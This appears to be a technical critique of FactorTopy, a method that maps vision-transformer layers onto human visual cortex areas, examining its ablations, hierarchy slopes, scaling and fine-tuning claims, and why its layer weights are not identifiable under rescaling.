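Training minimises the smooth L1 loss, which penalises errors below 0.1 standard deviations by their square and larger errors by their absolute size. The model explains only about 13% of the variance, so most errors are well above 0.1 standard deviations. Training therefore mostly reduces absolute errors, which makes the fit less sensitive to unusually large responses than ridge regression would be. The final model is still evaluated by R², which uses squared errors.

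In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Yang and colleagues saved ten copies of each model from different points in training, chosen by validation score. They then averaged whichever combination of copies gave the best score on the test set. The test set should play no part in choosing the model, so the reported scores are probably a little too high. The effect is likely to be small and similar for different versions of the model, but it is a reason for caution about differences of 0.001 or 0.002.

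A full fit takes one to three hours, depending on the number of layers. The same version of the paper also recommends a quicker fit with about 3,000 images, which takes 30 minutes for a 12-layer network on one graphics card. The researchers chose this number as a good trade-off after comparing scores and maps for different amounts of data. Anyone mapping a new network can reuse the existing brain recordings, so each map requires few extra resources.

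### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time to find out which ones matter. A version without a selector takes a plain average instead, for example over all layers or all image locations. These tests used a 24-layer CLIP network. The scores are averages of three runs, with a stated margin of ±0.001. The V1 and V3 columns cover only the lower (ventral) part of each area.

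| Version | All voxels | V1 | V3 | EBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.132 | 0.205 | 0.179 | 0.175 |
| without smoothness | 0.130 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.174 |
| without layer selection | 0.125 | 0.181 | 0.162 | 0.174 |
| without space selection | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.175 |
| without scale selection | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 0.175 |

Location selection matters most. Without it, the score for V1 falls by more than half, as expected in an area where each voxel responds to a particular part of the visual field. Layer selection matters less, accounting for about 5% of the overall score. Scale selection, which FactorTopy adds to the competition-winning design, makes hardly any difference.

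The evidence for the layer maps is weaker in EBA, the body area. Removing any one of the parts changes its score by at most 0.001. Averaging all 24 layers works about as well as choosing among them, so the score gives almost no reason to trust one choice of layers over another. This shows that the layer selector is not needed to predict EBA, but not that all layers are equally informative about it, because the averaging version can still strengthen or weaken a layer through the transformation Bₗ. In V1, the layer selector improves the prediction by 0.024, which is at least some evidence for its choices.

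The smoothness constraint changes the map's appearance much more than its score. Yang and colleagues show CLIP's map with and without the constraint, and report that smoothness "significantly improved selection certainty". The smooth map is brighter and has cleaner patches of colour, but overall R² rises only from 0.130 to 0.132. The two maps would give a reader quite different impressions of how neatly the network fits the brain, even though they predict the responses almost equally well.

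The extra certainty may still be justified. A single voxel's responses may be too noisy to identify its best layer, and pooling information from neighbours is a standard way to reduce noise. The smooth map could then be much more accurate even though the predictions barely improve. But the constraint could also produce tidy patches where the data do not favour any particular layer. The ablation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whether the data determine the layer weights at all is a separate problem.

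FactorTopy also did better than simpler or more compute-intensive alternatives that the researchers rebuilt with the same CLIP network. A model using only class tokens scored 0.100, and one that compressed all the patch tokens into a single list for every voxel scored 0.122. A version of GNet's design scored 0.124 and took about 30 times as long to train as FactorTopy. Letting each voxel sample three locations instead of one raised FactorTopy's score to 0.134. These comparisons support the design as a way of predicting brain responses, but they are weaker evidence for the map, because a better choice of location can improve predictions even if the choice of layer is no better.

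### Checks on the layer map

The most direct check of the layer selector is to train a separate model on each layer and see which predicts best. Yang and colleagues did this and report that the selector's weights matched the scores of the single-layer models. This is evidence that the weights reflect real differences between layers rather than accidents of training.

However, they ran this check with class tokens only, leaving out the patch tokens and the choice of location, which are essential in the early visual areas. In V1, the model that used only class tokens scored 0.085, compared with 0.205 for the full FactorTopy. The check would miss a layer whose patch tokens are excellent for predicting V1 but whose class token is uninformative. The agreement therefore supports the maps best in higher areas, where the class token predicts well. In EBA, the class-token model scored 0.173, almost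 as much as the full model.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on the random numbers that set the model's starting weights. They repeated the fit from three different starting points for each participant, using CLIP and MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The maps were consistent for participants 1 and 2, but less so for participant 3, who also had the lowest brain score (an R² of 0.104 for CLIP, compared with 0.132 and 0.154 for the other two). This suggests that the method needs fairly clean data to produce a consistent map.

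For the first two participants, the check rules out the possibility that the map depends on where the fitting started. It does not show how much the map depends on the photographs or the design of the selectors, because these were the same in every run. Every run also included the smoothness constraint and the temporary reward for spreading the weights, so any bias from either would appear in all three maps.

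## What the maps were said to show about networks

Yang and colleagues used FactorTopy to compare 18 vision transformers and an image-generating network. They drew conclusions about how training, size and fine-tuning affect what a network's layers compute. They also reduced each layer map to one number, the hierarchy slope, because coloured brain maps are hard to compare by eye.

### The hierarchy slope

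The slope measures how far the preferred layer moves from early to late between the early visual areas and the high-level ones. The calculation starts by giving each voxel an average depth in the network. In a network with L layers, layer l has a depth of (l − 1)/(L − 1), so the first layer is at 0 and the last at 1. The voxel's depth is the average over layers, weighted by the layer selector:

dᵢ = Σₗ ωᵢₗ (l − 1)/(L − 1)

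Each voxel also gets an ideal depth tᵢ according to its area: 0 for V1, 0.33 for V2 and V3, 0.66 for OPA and 1 for EBA. A linear regression then predicts the actual depth from the ideal one:

dᵢ ≈ b₀ + βtᵢ

The hierarchy slope is β. The line's value for V1 is b₀, and its value for EBA is b₁ = b₀ + β.

For example, take a network with 11 layers, so that depth rises by 0.1 per layer, and one voxel from each of the four levels. The V1 voxel puts half its weight on layer 3 and half on layer 5, which gives a depth of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. Suppose the other three voxels have depths of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. The ideal depths average 0.5 and the actual depths average 0.55. The slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the ideal depths:

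β = (0.125 + 0.008 + 0.008 + 0.125) / (0.25 + 0.028 + 0.028 + 0.25) ≈ 0.48

The line runs from b₀ = 0.55 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.31 to b₁ = 0.79. A slope of 1 would require V1 to match only the first layer and EBA only the last. If the selector spread its weight evenly over the layers for every voxel, every depth would be 0.5 and the slope would be 0.

The average depth hides how a voxel's weight is spread across layers. A V1 voxel with a weight of 0.7 on the first layer and 0.3 on the last would also have a depth of 0.3. The slope depends on the range of depths as well as their order. Areas with depths of 0.50, 0.53, 0.57 and 0.60 would be in perfect order, but the slope would be only 0.10. A low slope may therefore mean that the selector hardly distinguishes between layers, rather than that the layers are in the wrong order.

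The ideal depths are also a choice. EBA alone represents the top of the hierarchy, while FFA and PPA are left out. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only coarse regions and ignored feedback between them. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* cites an earlier score of this kind, the "brain hierarchy score" that Nonaka and colleagues published in 2021.

### Networks trained for different tasks

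Earlier research had matched early layers to early visual areas and late layers to high-level ones. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain* (2026) points out that one such fMRI mapping used only AlexNet, which left open whether the pattern holds for other designs and kinds of training. Yang and colleagues kept to one design, the vision transformer, and varied the training. Besides CLIP, MAE and DINOv2, they mapped a classifier trained on ImageNet's labeled photographs; SAM, which outlines objects; and MoCov3, which learns without labels by matching the output of a slowly updated copy of itself.

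CLIP's layers followed the order of the brain's visual areas most clearly. Its layer 4 mostly matched V1, and its last two layers matched EBA and FFA. The last layer of the ImageNet classifier matched mid-level areas on the side of the brain, and SAM's last layer matched other mid-level areas. The last layers of MAE and DINOv2 did not appear on the map.

Yang and colleagues infer from this that image labels are "more primitive" than language, that outlining objects is a mid-level task, and that the last stage of filling in missing patches departs from what the brain does. They suggest that CLIP's last layer matches EBA and FFA because its captions mention bodies and faces. These are reasonable hypotheses, but the map does not test them. Retraining CLIP without the captions that mention people could test the caption hypothesis.

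Some of the contrasts are also weaker than the colours make them look. The colours leave out the smaller weights, which Yang and colleagues show in the first version of their paper. There, DINOv2's last two layers weakly follow the pattern of layer 10, and the ImageNet classifier's last layer has some weight everywhere except in EBA and FFA. Yang and colleagues have also changed their description of SAM's last layer, which the paper places in mid-level areas and their project page in low-level ones.

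The participants' maps differ too. For both CLIP and the ImageNet classifier, the maps for participants 2 and 3 lack the distinct face region found in participant 1's map. A researcher who had scanned only participant 2 would have had less reason to connect CLIP's last layer with faces.

The image generator was Stable Diffusion, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise and uses the same layers at every step. Its layers hardly differed in which brain areas they matched, so Yang and colleagues fixed one layer and matched the voxels to 50 time steps instead. This produced a clearer division, with EBA matched to about step 30 and the mid-level areas to steps 35 and 40. But in the first version of their paper, models restricted to step 30 predicted EBA less well (R² of 0.163) than models restricted to any of the later steps tested, from 35 to 50 (0.169 or 0.170). The two results are not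 strictly comparable, because the restricted models could use all the layers, but the scores are still a reason to doubt that step 30 has a special connection with bodies.

The channel weights raise a similar doubt about labels. In CLIP, DINOv2, MoCov3 and Stable Diffusion, the predictions for the face area (FFA) and body area (EBA) relied on the same cluster of channels. Yang and colleagues also made pictures of the features that predict each area. The pictures for FFA, EBA and the visual word form area, which is known for its response to writing, all included patterns that depended on whether a person was anywhere in the photograph. The features may detect people in all three cases, despite the areas' different labels.

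### Equal brain scores, different slopes

The table gives the results for all 18 transformers, from the smallest version of each to the largest. For CLIP, the amount of training data also increases.

| Network | Hierarchy slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.11, 0.32, 0.50, 0.53 | 0.083, 0.117, 0.131, 0.132 |
| ImageNet classifier | 0.39, 0.27 | 0.121, 0.117 |
| MAE | 0.32, 0.37, 0.20 | 0.128, 0.129, 0.132 |
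| DINOv2 | 0.41, 0.25, 0.16 | 0.128, 0.125, 0.123 |
| MoCov3 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.126, 0.127, 0.124 |
| SAM | 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.111, 0.117, 0.120 |

The largest CLIP and the largest MAE both have an R² of 0.132, but CLIP's slope is 0.53 and MAE's is 0.20. From differences like this, Yang and colleagues draw what they consider their main insight, that two networks can contain equally useful information for predicting the brain but arrange it differently across their layers. A brain score doesn't measure this arrangement, so the map adds information.

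On a more sceptical reading, the R² score does not validate the map. R² is the only part of the result that the researchers check against new brain responses, and it measures the accuracy of the predictions, not of the layer weights. If two networks score equally but produce different maps, neither map is necessarily wrong, because each network offers its own set of features, but the equal scores do not show that the difference between the maps is real. One test would be to fit MAE again with its layers forced into CLIP's order. A clear fall in R² would be evidence for MAE's own arrangement, while an unchanged score would mean that both arrangements fit the brain data equally well.

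The paper contains no such test, but its other results suggest which part of the difference to trust. The fitted line runs from 0.35 in V1 to 0.88 in EBA for CLIP, and from 0.46 to 0.66 for MAE. The two lines differ by 0.11 in V1 and 0.22 in EBA, so EBA accounts for two-thirds of the difference in slope. For the large CLIP, removing the layer selector lowered the score in V1 but hardly changed it in EBA. If the same is true of MAE, most of the difference comes from the area where the predictions depend least on the choice of layer.

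Training affects how well a network predicts the brain. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain* cites a 2014 study by Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte in which networks trained with labels matched the cortex far better than unsupervised models. But among the 12-layer transformers here, the classifier trained with ImageNet labels has an R² of 0.121, slightly below MAE, DINOv2 and MoCov3, which were trained without labels.

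### Larger networks

Yang and colleagues report that CLIP becomes more like the brain's hierarchy as it grows, while other networks become less like it. They suggest that better alignment with the brain may be one way to find models that scale well. But the comparison is not a fair test of size, because the CLIP versions differ in several ways at once:

| CLIP version | Layers | Patch width in pixels | Training images | Slope |
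|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 12 | 32 | 1.4 million | 0.11 |
| M | 12 | 32 | 14 million | 0.32 |
| L | 12 | 16 | 140 million | 0.50 |
| XL | 24 | 14 | 1 billion | 0.53 |

Only the step from S to M changes a single factor, the amount of data, and it nearly triples the slope. The step from M to L uses ten times as much data and also divides the image into 196 patches instead of 49. The step from L to XL is the only one that adds layers, but it also uses about seven times as much data. The slope rises by 0.03 in that step, and the paper gives no margin of error for slopes. These results are fairly good evidence that training CLIP on more data increases its slope, but they provide little evidence about the effect of network size.

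For the other networks, the amount of training data stays the same as the size changes, so the contrast between CLIP and the rest could come from adding data for CLIP but not for the others. The networks within the other families also differ in more than size. The smaller versions of DINOv2 learned to imitate a larger one, so the 12-layer version differs from the larger one in training as well as size.

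MAE is an exception to the reported trend of slope decreasing with network size. Its slope rises from 0.32 in the base version to 0.37 in the large one, then falls to 0.20 in the huge one. The published text leaves MAE out of its list of networks that follow the trend, but a caption still says that every network except CLIP follows it. The appendix to the first version by Yang and colleagues describes MAE's rise and fall correctly.

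Even where the slope falls steadily, it can fall for different reasons. In the largest DINOv2, which has 40 layers, the fitted depths of 0.76 for V1 and 0.92 for EBA correspond roughly to layers 31 and 37. The areas are still in order on average, but they all match the last quarter of the network. The paper's conclusion that the network's hierarchy no longer aligns with the brain is therefore too strong. In the largest SAM, which has 32 layers, V1 and EBA match about layers 19 and 21. An uncertain selector would produce depths this close to the middle, and Yang and colleagues report that the selector was less certain about the early visual areas in the larger SAM networks.

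The slope and the brain score (R²) do not change together consistently. As SAM grows, its R² rises and its slope falls, but as DINOv2 grows, both fall.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further, usually on a smaller set of data for a new task. It can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses abilities it had before. Yang and colleagues argue that networks with a brain-like hierarchy suffer less from this. On their project page, they make the stronger claim that such a hierarchy "predicts fine-tuning robustness".

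They tested four 12-layer networks on classifying photographs of skin lesions (ISIC) and land use in satellite images (EuroSAT). Each network learned from only 50 images per class, with 3,000 training steps that could change every layer. As Yang and colleagues explain in a short version of the paper, they then froze the network and fitted a new encoding model to it. If the brain score fell, the network must have lost information useful for predicting the brain, or changed it into a form that FactorTopy could not use, because the new fit could find features that had only moved to other channels or layers.

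The accuracy figures in the last two columns come from the first version by Yang and colleagues.

| Network | Slope before | R² before | R² after ISIC | R² after EuroSAT | ISIC accuracy | EuroSAT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.50 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.640 | 0.954 |
| DINOv2 | 0.41 | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.082 | 0.622 | 0.946 |
| MAE | 0.32 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.113 | 0.589 | 0.936 |
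| SAM | 0.15 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.627 | 0.885 |

CLIP lost 12% of its brain score after ISIC and 15% after EuroSAT, while DINOv2 lost 34% and 36%. These two networks had the highest initial slopes, so the slope does not explain why DINOv2 lost so much more than CLIP. MAE had a lower slope than either and lost the least. Across the four networks, the rank correlation between slope and the share of the score kept is zero for both tasks. Four networks are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results do not support the one the researchers claim.

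Yang and colleagues instead base their argument on the maps after fine-tuning, in which they see a strong hierarchy in CLIP and MAE and little of it in SAM and DINOv2. They do not report slopes for these maps, and their descriptions vary. An overview table in the first version of their paper lists MAE and DINOv2 as networks whose late layers changed, but the published version counts MAE among the networks that kept their structure. Even CLIP's map changed after fine-tuning on ISIC. Its last layer then matched V1, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that the network uses high-level information for a low-level task.

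A more basic problem is how forgetting was measured. Catastrophic forgetting normally means a loss of performance on the old task, which for CLIP is matching images with captions. Yang and colleagues instead measured the fall in brain score, and did not test whether any of the networks could still do their original tasks. DINOv2 might have lost features that help to predict fMRI responses but kept those it needs for its original task. Measuring forgetting by brain score also makes the claim nearly circular, because it then amounts to the claim that networks with a brain-like layout continue to resemble the brain.

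Yang and colleagues also report, in the appendix to the first version of their paper, that the networks' accuracy on the new tasks after fine-tuning did not correlate with how much their layout had changed. For example, DINOv2 lost the most brain score but was the second most accurate on EuroSAT, while MAE lost the least and was the least accurate on ISIC.

### Predicting performance from regional scores

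Yang and colleagues also claim that a network that scores highly in a particular brain region is better suited to related tasks. A network that predicts the body area well, for example, should be a good starting point for tasks involving bodies. The part of the paper that makes this claim does not test any such task. It relies on other researchers' findings that Stable Diffusion's features are useful for outlining objects and for matching corresponding parts of different images. These findings fit the claim, because Stable Diffusion predicts all the regions fairly well, but for the same reason they cannot link a particular region to a particular task.

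The fine-tuning results allow a rough check. Yang and colleagues attached the classifier to different layers and found that accuracy on EuroSAT peaked at the last or second-last layer. They concluded that this task relies on high-level features. The four networks' scores in EBA were 0.176 for CLIP, 0.174 for DINOv2, 0.165 for MAE and 0.127 for SAM, and their accuracy on EuroSAT follows the same order. Two random orderings of four items would match one time in 24, so this is mildly encouraging. But the hierarchy slopes also follow this order, and the results cannot show which of these properties matters, if either does.

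On ISIC, however, the V1 score did not predict accuracy. The researchers say that the task relies on low-level features, so networks with higher V1 scores should do better, but MAE had the highest V1 score, 0.219, and the lowest accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers described the task poorly. Accuracy peaked at layer 7 for CLIP and at middle to late layers for the other networks, well after the layer that CLIP's map assigns to V1. But if researchers have to run the task to find out which brain region is relevant, the regional scores are not much use for predicting performance.

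Older evidence also counts against a simple link between brain scores and performance. Brain-Score, a public benchmark from 2018, ranks networks by how well they predict neural responses and behaviour. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain*, Brain-Score's results showed that networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet are not necessarily more brain-like.

### Comparing networks in a shared space

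FactorTopy maps each network separately, so one network's channels cannot be compared directly with another's. In *AlignedCut*, Yang, Gee and Shi (2024) use brain prediction to put several networks into one set of channels. They mapped all 12 layers of CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, using brain responses from one participant.

The networks need aligning because they can have the same channels in different orders. Suppose network A has one channel for people and one for sky, in that order, and network B has the same channels in reverse. A patch showing a person gives (3, 1) in A and (1, 3) in B. The cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, is 6/10 = 0.6. Swapping B's channels makes both lists (3, 1) and raises the similarity to 1.

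AlignedCut learns a more general version of this swap. It gives each layer of each network its own linear transformation, averages the transformed activations over all layers and image patches, and predicts every voxel from the result with one shared set of weights. With Vᵢ for the activations of layer i, Wᵢ for its transformation, β for the shared weights and n for the total number of layers, the prediction is

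ŷ = mean over patches of [(1/n) Σᵢ VᵢWᵢ]β + constant

Because β is the same for every layer, a shared channel has the same relation to the brain wherever it appears. The product VᵢWᵢβ gives each patch its own profile of contributions to the voxels, which Yang and colleagues use to describe what the patch represents. But the scans test only the average over all patches and layers. No measurement separately confirms the profile of a single patch, which follows from the model's assumption that contributions add up.

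Both the brain data and the original network shape the shared space. When Yang and colleagues used brain prediction as the main guide, the transformed activations became worse at separating objects, so they added a penalty for changing how the original network groups patches. With the penalty, R² also rose from 0.188 to 0.196. These scores are not comparable with FactorTopy's because they come from a different release of the brain data.

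The next step is spectral clustering, which divides a graph into groups by cutting its weakest connections. Each patch in each layer is a point in the graph, and the connection between two points has strength exp(c − 1), where c is their cosine similarity. The strength ranges from about 0.14 for points with opposite directions to 1 for points with the same direction. With 1,000 images, 36 layers and 197 tokens per layer, the graph has about seven million points. Yang and colleagues did the calculation for a sample of 50,000 and gave each remaining point the average result of the sampled points most similar to it.

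The groups separate objects from their backgrounds in the middle layers of all three networks, and in CLIP's later layers they also separate different kinds of object. The researchers compared CLIP's groups with outlines drawn by people. They scored the match by mean intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. CLIP scored about 0.6 for separating objects from backgrounds at layer 4 (counting layers from 0) and stayed near that level until layer 10. Its score for telling 20 categories apart was about 0.2 at layer 4 and peaked at about 0.5 at layers 9 and 10.

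Yang and colleagues call this segmentation unsupervised because the clustering does not use labels, but the evaluation does. It uses the true outlines to find the centre of each class, assigns patches according to those centres, and keeps the best of ten thresholds for each layer. This is fair for its purpose of comparing layers, but the scores do not measure how well the method would segment images without labels.

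The only control without brain data is CLIP's activations before alignment, which gave slightly better segmentation than the aligned ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this loss among the method's limitations. The finding that CLIP separates objects from backgrounds before it separates categories therefore does not depend on the brain data. The brain data add a common space for the three networks and names for the channels.

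Targets other than the brain might provide a common space just as well. In a LessWrong discussion of *AlignedCut*, a reader suggested training smaller networks to predict the activations of a large reference network, which would be cheaper than collecting brain scans. The paper does not test whether the brain makes a better target than another network, nor does it include a test with shuffled brain responses. The project page calls the human visual cortex a "universal reference frame", but the preprint used only one person's cortex and does not test whether another person's would give the same groups.

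The names are not very precise either. Patches from foreground objects contributed positively to V1 through V4 and FFA, and negatively to the scene areas OPA and PPA. Background patches showed the reverse. This pattern held for objects in general, and a group containing snakes and turtles also contributed positively to FFA. A network channel that contributes to FFA may therefore respond to almost any object in the foreground, so calling it a face channel would be misleading.

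### The networks in the published maps

The networks in these maps use methods published between 2021 and 2023. Most of the transformers have 12 or 24 layers, and the largest has 40. The findings about CLIP or DINOv2 may not apply to later models, especially since CLIP's slope changed so much with the amount of training data. FactorTopy needs a network's internal activations, so outside researchers can apply it to a newer model only if the developer gives them access.

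More recent work also compares vision models with brains, but often with different questions or methods. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) is about what causes the resemblance, while *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain* uses EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp. *SAEs-BrainMap* looks for matches between brain regions and the features found by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set.

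## How the regression can determine the map

The largest CLIP and the largest MAE have the same brain score but different maps. A single network can also have different maps with the same score, because different sets of layer weights can give exactly the same predictions. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the fitting rule together fix it to a single value. If the layer weights are not identifiable, the brain responses are compatible with several maps, and the published map depends on the penalty, the scale of the activations or the course of training.

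### Duplicated and mixed features

The simplest case is a feature that appears twice. Suppose layers 5 and 6 of a network each contain a unit with the same activation x for every photograph, and a voxel's response is also x. The prediction is

ŷ = w₅x + w₆x = (w₅ + w₆)x

The fit is perfect whenever the two weights add up to 1. The voxel would seem to match layer 5 if the weights were 1 and 0, and layer 6 if they were 0 and 1. No amount of brain data could distinguish between these solutions. Ridge regression does give a single answer, an equal split, but only because equal weights have the smallest penalty (½² + ½² = 0.5, compared with 1² + 0² = 1).

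The equal split also depends on the two units having the same scale. If the unit in layer 6 outputs 2x instead of x, the predictions are perfect whenever w₅ + 2w₆ = 1, and the penalty is smallest at w₅ = 0.2 and w₆ = 0.4. Layer 5 then contributes 0.2x to the prediction and layer 6 contributes 0.8x, so a researcher would attribute four-fifths of the prediction to layer 6, even though doubling its output added no information. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation before the fit would restore the equal split. In real networks, neighbouring layers are similar but not identical, so the brain data contain some evidence about which one fits better. With responses as noisy as fMRI's, this evidence may be too weak to outweigh the penalty.

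Mixing features hides a different kind of information. As with the sum and difference of the face and outdoor units described earlier, any mixture that a researcher could undo leaves the best linear predictions unchanged. Let x be the list of activations in one network and z = Ax the list in another, where A is an invertible matrix. The second network can reproduce any prediction w · x of the first by using the weights v = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w, because

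v · z = w · x

With enough photographs, regression without a penalty therefore makes the same predictions from both networks. Its score can't show whether a network has one unit for faces or spreads that information across 50 units.

Ridge regression removes only part of this freedom. If A is a rotation, the sum of the squared weights stays the same, so ridge regression also gives both networks the same predictions. If A stretches some features and shrinks others, the predictions can change, because a feature with large activations needs only a small weight, which is penalized less. A difference between two ridge scores may therefore reflect the scale of the features rather than the information in them.

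Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) give formal definitions for cases like these in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. They call a network's representation identifiable "up to" a class of transformations, such as rotations, if any two solutions differ only by a transformation in that class. A representation is statistically identifiable if repeated training always leads to the same one, up to such a transformation, and structurally identifiable if it also corresponds to some real but unobserved factor behind the data.

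Nelson and colleagues distinguish statistical from structural identifiability in trained networks, and the distinction is useful for brain maps too. Refitting FactorTopy from new starting points tests something like statistical identifiability. Repeated fits cannot establish that a layer matches the face area, because that claim requires something closer to structural identifiability.

An earlier theoretical result shows that, with unlimited data and perfect training, a classifier retrained from scratch would learn the same activations in the layer before its output, up to an unknown linear transformation. The retrained copies could have quite different individual units, yet regression without a penalty would give them the same brain score. Nelson and colleagues find that independent components analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the activations, can resolve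 much of this ambiguity. This evidence about the network's units comes from its activations alone, without any brain data.

### Rescaling FactorTopy's layers

FactorTopy has a similar freedom in its layer weights, which are what the maps show. Yang and colleagues do not discuss it, but it follows from their equations. Let hᵢₗ be the mixture of patch features and class token that the model takes from layer l for voxel i:

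hᵢₗ = (1 − αᵢ)pᵢₗ + αᵢgₗ

The predicted response is then

ŷᵢ = wᵢ · Σₗ ωᵢₗhᵢₗ + bᵢ

Now choose any positive number cₗ for each layer and make three changes:

1. Multiply the output of the layer's transformation Bₗ by cₗ. This turns hᵢₗ into cₗhᵢₗ, because the later steps only take weighted averages of that output.
2. Divide each layer weight ωᵢₗ by cₗ. Then divide the results by Zᵢ = Σₖ ωᵢₖ/cₖ, so that the voxel's layer weights still add up to 1.
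3. Multiply the voxel's channel weights wᵢ by Zᵢ.

The new prediction is

Zᵢwᵢ · Σₗ [ωᵢₗ/(cₗZᵢ)]cₗhᵢₗ + bᵢ = wᵢ · Σₗ ωᵢₗhᵢₗ + bᵢ

The factors cancel, so the prediction for every voxel and photograph stays the same. R² is therefore unchanged on both the training and test sets.

The map can still change. For example, in a network with two layers, a V1 voxel might have layer weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and an EBA voxel weights of 0.3 and 0.7. If c is 1 for layer 1 and 4 for layer 2, dividing the V1 weights by c gives 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, so the new weights are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.1/0.7 = 0.14. For EBA, dividing by c gives 0.3 and 0.175, so the new weights are 0.63 and 0.37.

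| | V1 before | V1 after | EBA before | EBA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weight on layer 1 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| weight on layer 2 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| colour on the map | layer 1 | layer 1 | layer 2 | layer 1 |
| confidence | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Before the change, the map shows a small hierarchy, with V1 matched to the early layer and EBA to the late one. Afterwards, both voxels have the colour of layer 1, and V1 is much brighter. The hierarchy slope, here the difference between the two voxels' weights on layer 2, falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

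The predictions stay the same after rescaling. Suppose there is only one shared channel, a photograph gives it a value of 2 in layer 1 and 1 in layer 2, and the V1 voxel's channel weight is 0.5. Leaving out the constant, the original prediction is 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.8. After rescaling, the layer 2 value is 4 and the channel weight is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The prediction is 0.35 × (0.857 × 2 + 0.143 × 4), which is again 0.8.

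Some comparisons between regions are unaffected by the change. For V1, the ratio of the weight on layer 1 to the weight on layer 2 is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 before the change and 6 after it. For EBA, it is 0.43 before and 1.71 after. Both ratios quadruple, so V1's remains 3.5 times EBA's. This odds ratio is the same for every choice of c. It supports the claim that V1 is weighted more towards layer 1 than EBA is, but not the claim that EBA matches layer 2.

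With only two layers, the hierarchy slope therefore keeps its sign, although other choices of c could bring it arbitrarily close to zero. With three layers, the sign can change. Suppose V1 has weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and EBA has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Their average depths are 0.35 and 0.55, a slope of 0.20. Setting c to 10 for layer 1 and leaving it unchanged for the other two changes the depths to 0.76 and 0.67, a slope of −0.09. The predictions are exactly the same, but the network's layers now appear to be in the opposite order to the brain's visual areas. The sign is guaranteed to stay the same only if the ratio of EBA's weight to V1's never falls from one layer to the next. In this example, the ratio rises from 0.33 to 5 and then falls to 1.

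### What might fix the scale

The derivation shows that the predictions alone do not determine the layer weights. Something else in the model or its training might determine them, so the details in the paper and its appendix matter.

One possibility is a step that forces every layer's transformed features to have the same scale. The pseudocode that Yang and colleagues published transforms each layer and passes the result to the later steps without normalising it, but it doesn't show what happens inside the transformation, which could include a normalising step. If a learned multiplier followed that step, as is common in neural networks, the scale would still be free.

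The smoothness constraint doesn't prevent the layer weights from being rescaled. The layer selector ends with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Subtracting log cₗ from the selector's output for layer l before the softmax is enough to divide that layer's weights by cₗ. The subtraction is the same for every voxel, so the selector's outputs vary no more between neighbouring voxels than they did before.

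Yang and colleagues trained the model with weight decay. Their learning rate was 0.001 and their decay setting was 0.01, so each step shrank the parameters by one part in 100,000. The models reached their best validation scores after 40,000 to 60,000 steps. If the learning rate stayed constant, decay alone would have shrunk a parameter by roughly 33% to 45% by then. This is enough to make some scales more likely than others. But weight decay depends on the size of the parameters, not on which layer resembles the brain area. If it fixes the scale, the map is identifiable only in the same sense as the equal split between duplicated features.

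The temporary reward for spreading the weights also depends on the scale, since it is largest when the values of c make the layer weights most even. The reward is gone by step 6,000 and the selectors settle only after about 10,000 steps, so it isn't part of the final objective, but it can still affect which solution the training reaches. When Yang and colleagues varied how long the reward lasted for DINOv2, R² was 0.126 for both 4,000 and 6,000 steps and 0.125 for 8,000. These brain scores are too close to justify choosing one duration over another.

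FactorTopy gave consistent maps from different random starting points for two of the three participants, so the training procedure seems to settle on similar scales each time. This may be because every run begins with transformations of similar size and follows the same schedule. *The Visual Target Matters* (2026) gives an example of how similar starting conditions can produce consistent results. It describes a method that uses a recording of a person's brain activity to find the image they saw. The method learns how much each of four components should draw on each layer of a vision network. The learned weights were almost identical across participants, with an average similarity between 0.991 and 0.995, where 1 is the maximum. But the researchers had set the starting values so that the components already favoured successively deeper layers, and they say the agreement does not show that this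 order would emerge without those starting values.

Yang and colleagues describe brain encoding as an under-constrained problem and propose smoothness and the separate selectors as remedies. The rescaling problem is different because it would remain even with unlimited, noise-free data.

None of this proves that the published maps are wrong, and some of their features are less sensitive to the layers' scales than others. A voxel with 99% of its weight on one of two layers would keep its colour unless their relative scale changed by a factor of more than 99. Differences between brain areas are also less likely to come from the scales than the position of the whole map is. In CLIP, V1 and EBA match opposite ends of the network, which would be hard to produce by changing the scales alone. In DINOv2, no voxels mapped to the first half of the layers in any of the three model sizes. A mismatch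 in scale between early and late layers could produce this pattern, because it pushes all the voxels in the same direction.

The channel weights can also change without affecting the predictions. Applying the same invertible matrix to the shared channels of every layer, and compensating in the channel weights, leaves all the predictions the same but alters how similar the voxels' weights are. Suppose three voxels have weights of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 0) on two channels. Voxel 1 is at a distance of 1 from voxel 2 and 2 from voxel 3. Dividing channel 2 by four and multiplying its weights by four gives voxel 2 weights of (1, 4), so voxel 1 is now closer to voxel 3. The 20 clusters of voxels that Yang and colleagues report could therefore change while the predictions stay the same, although voxels with identical weights would stay together.

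### Quantities that survive the rescaling

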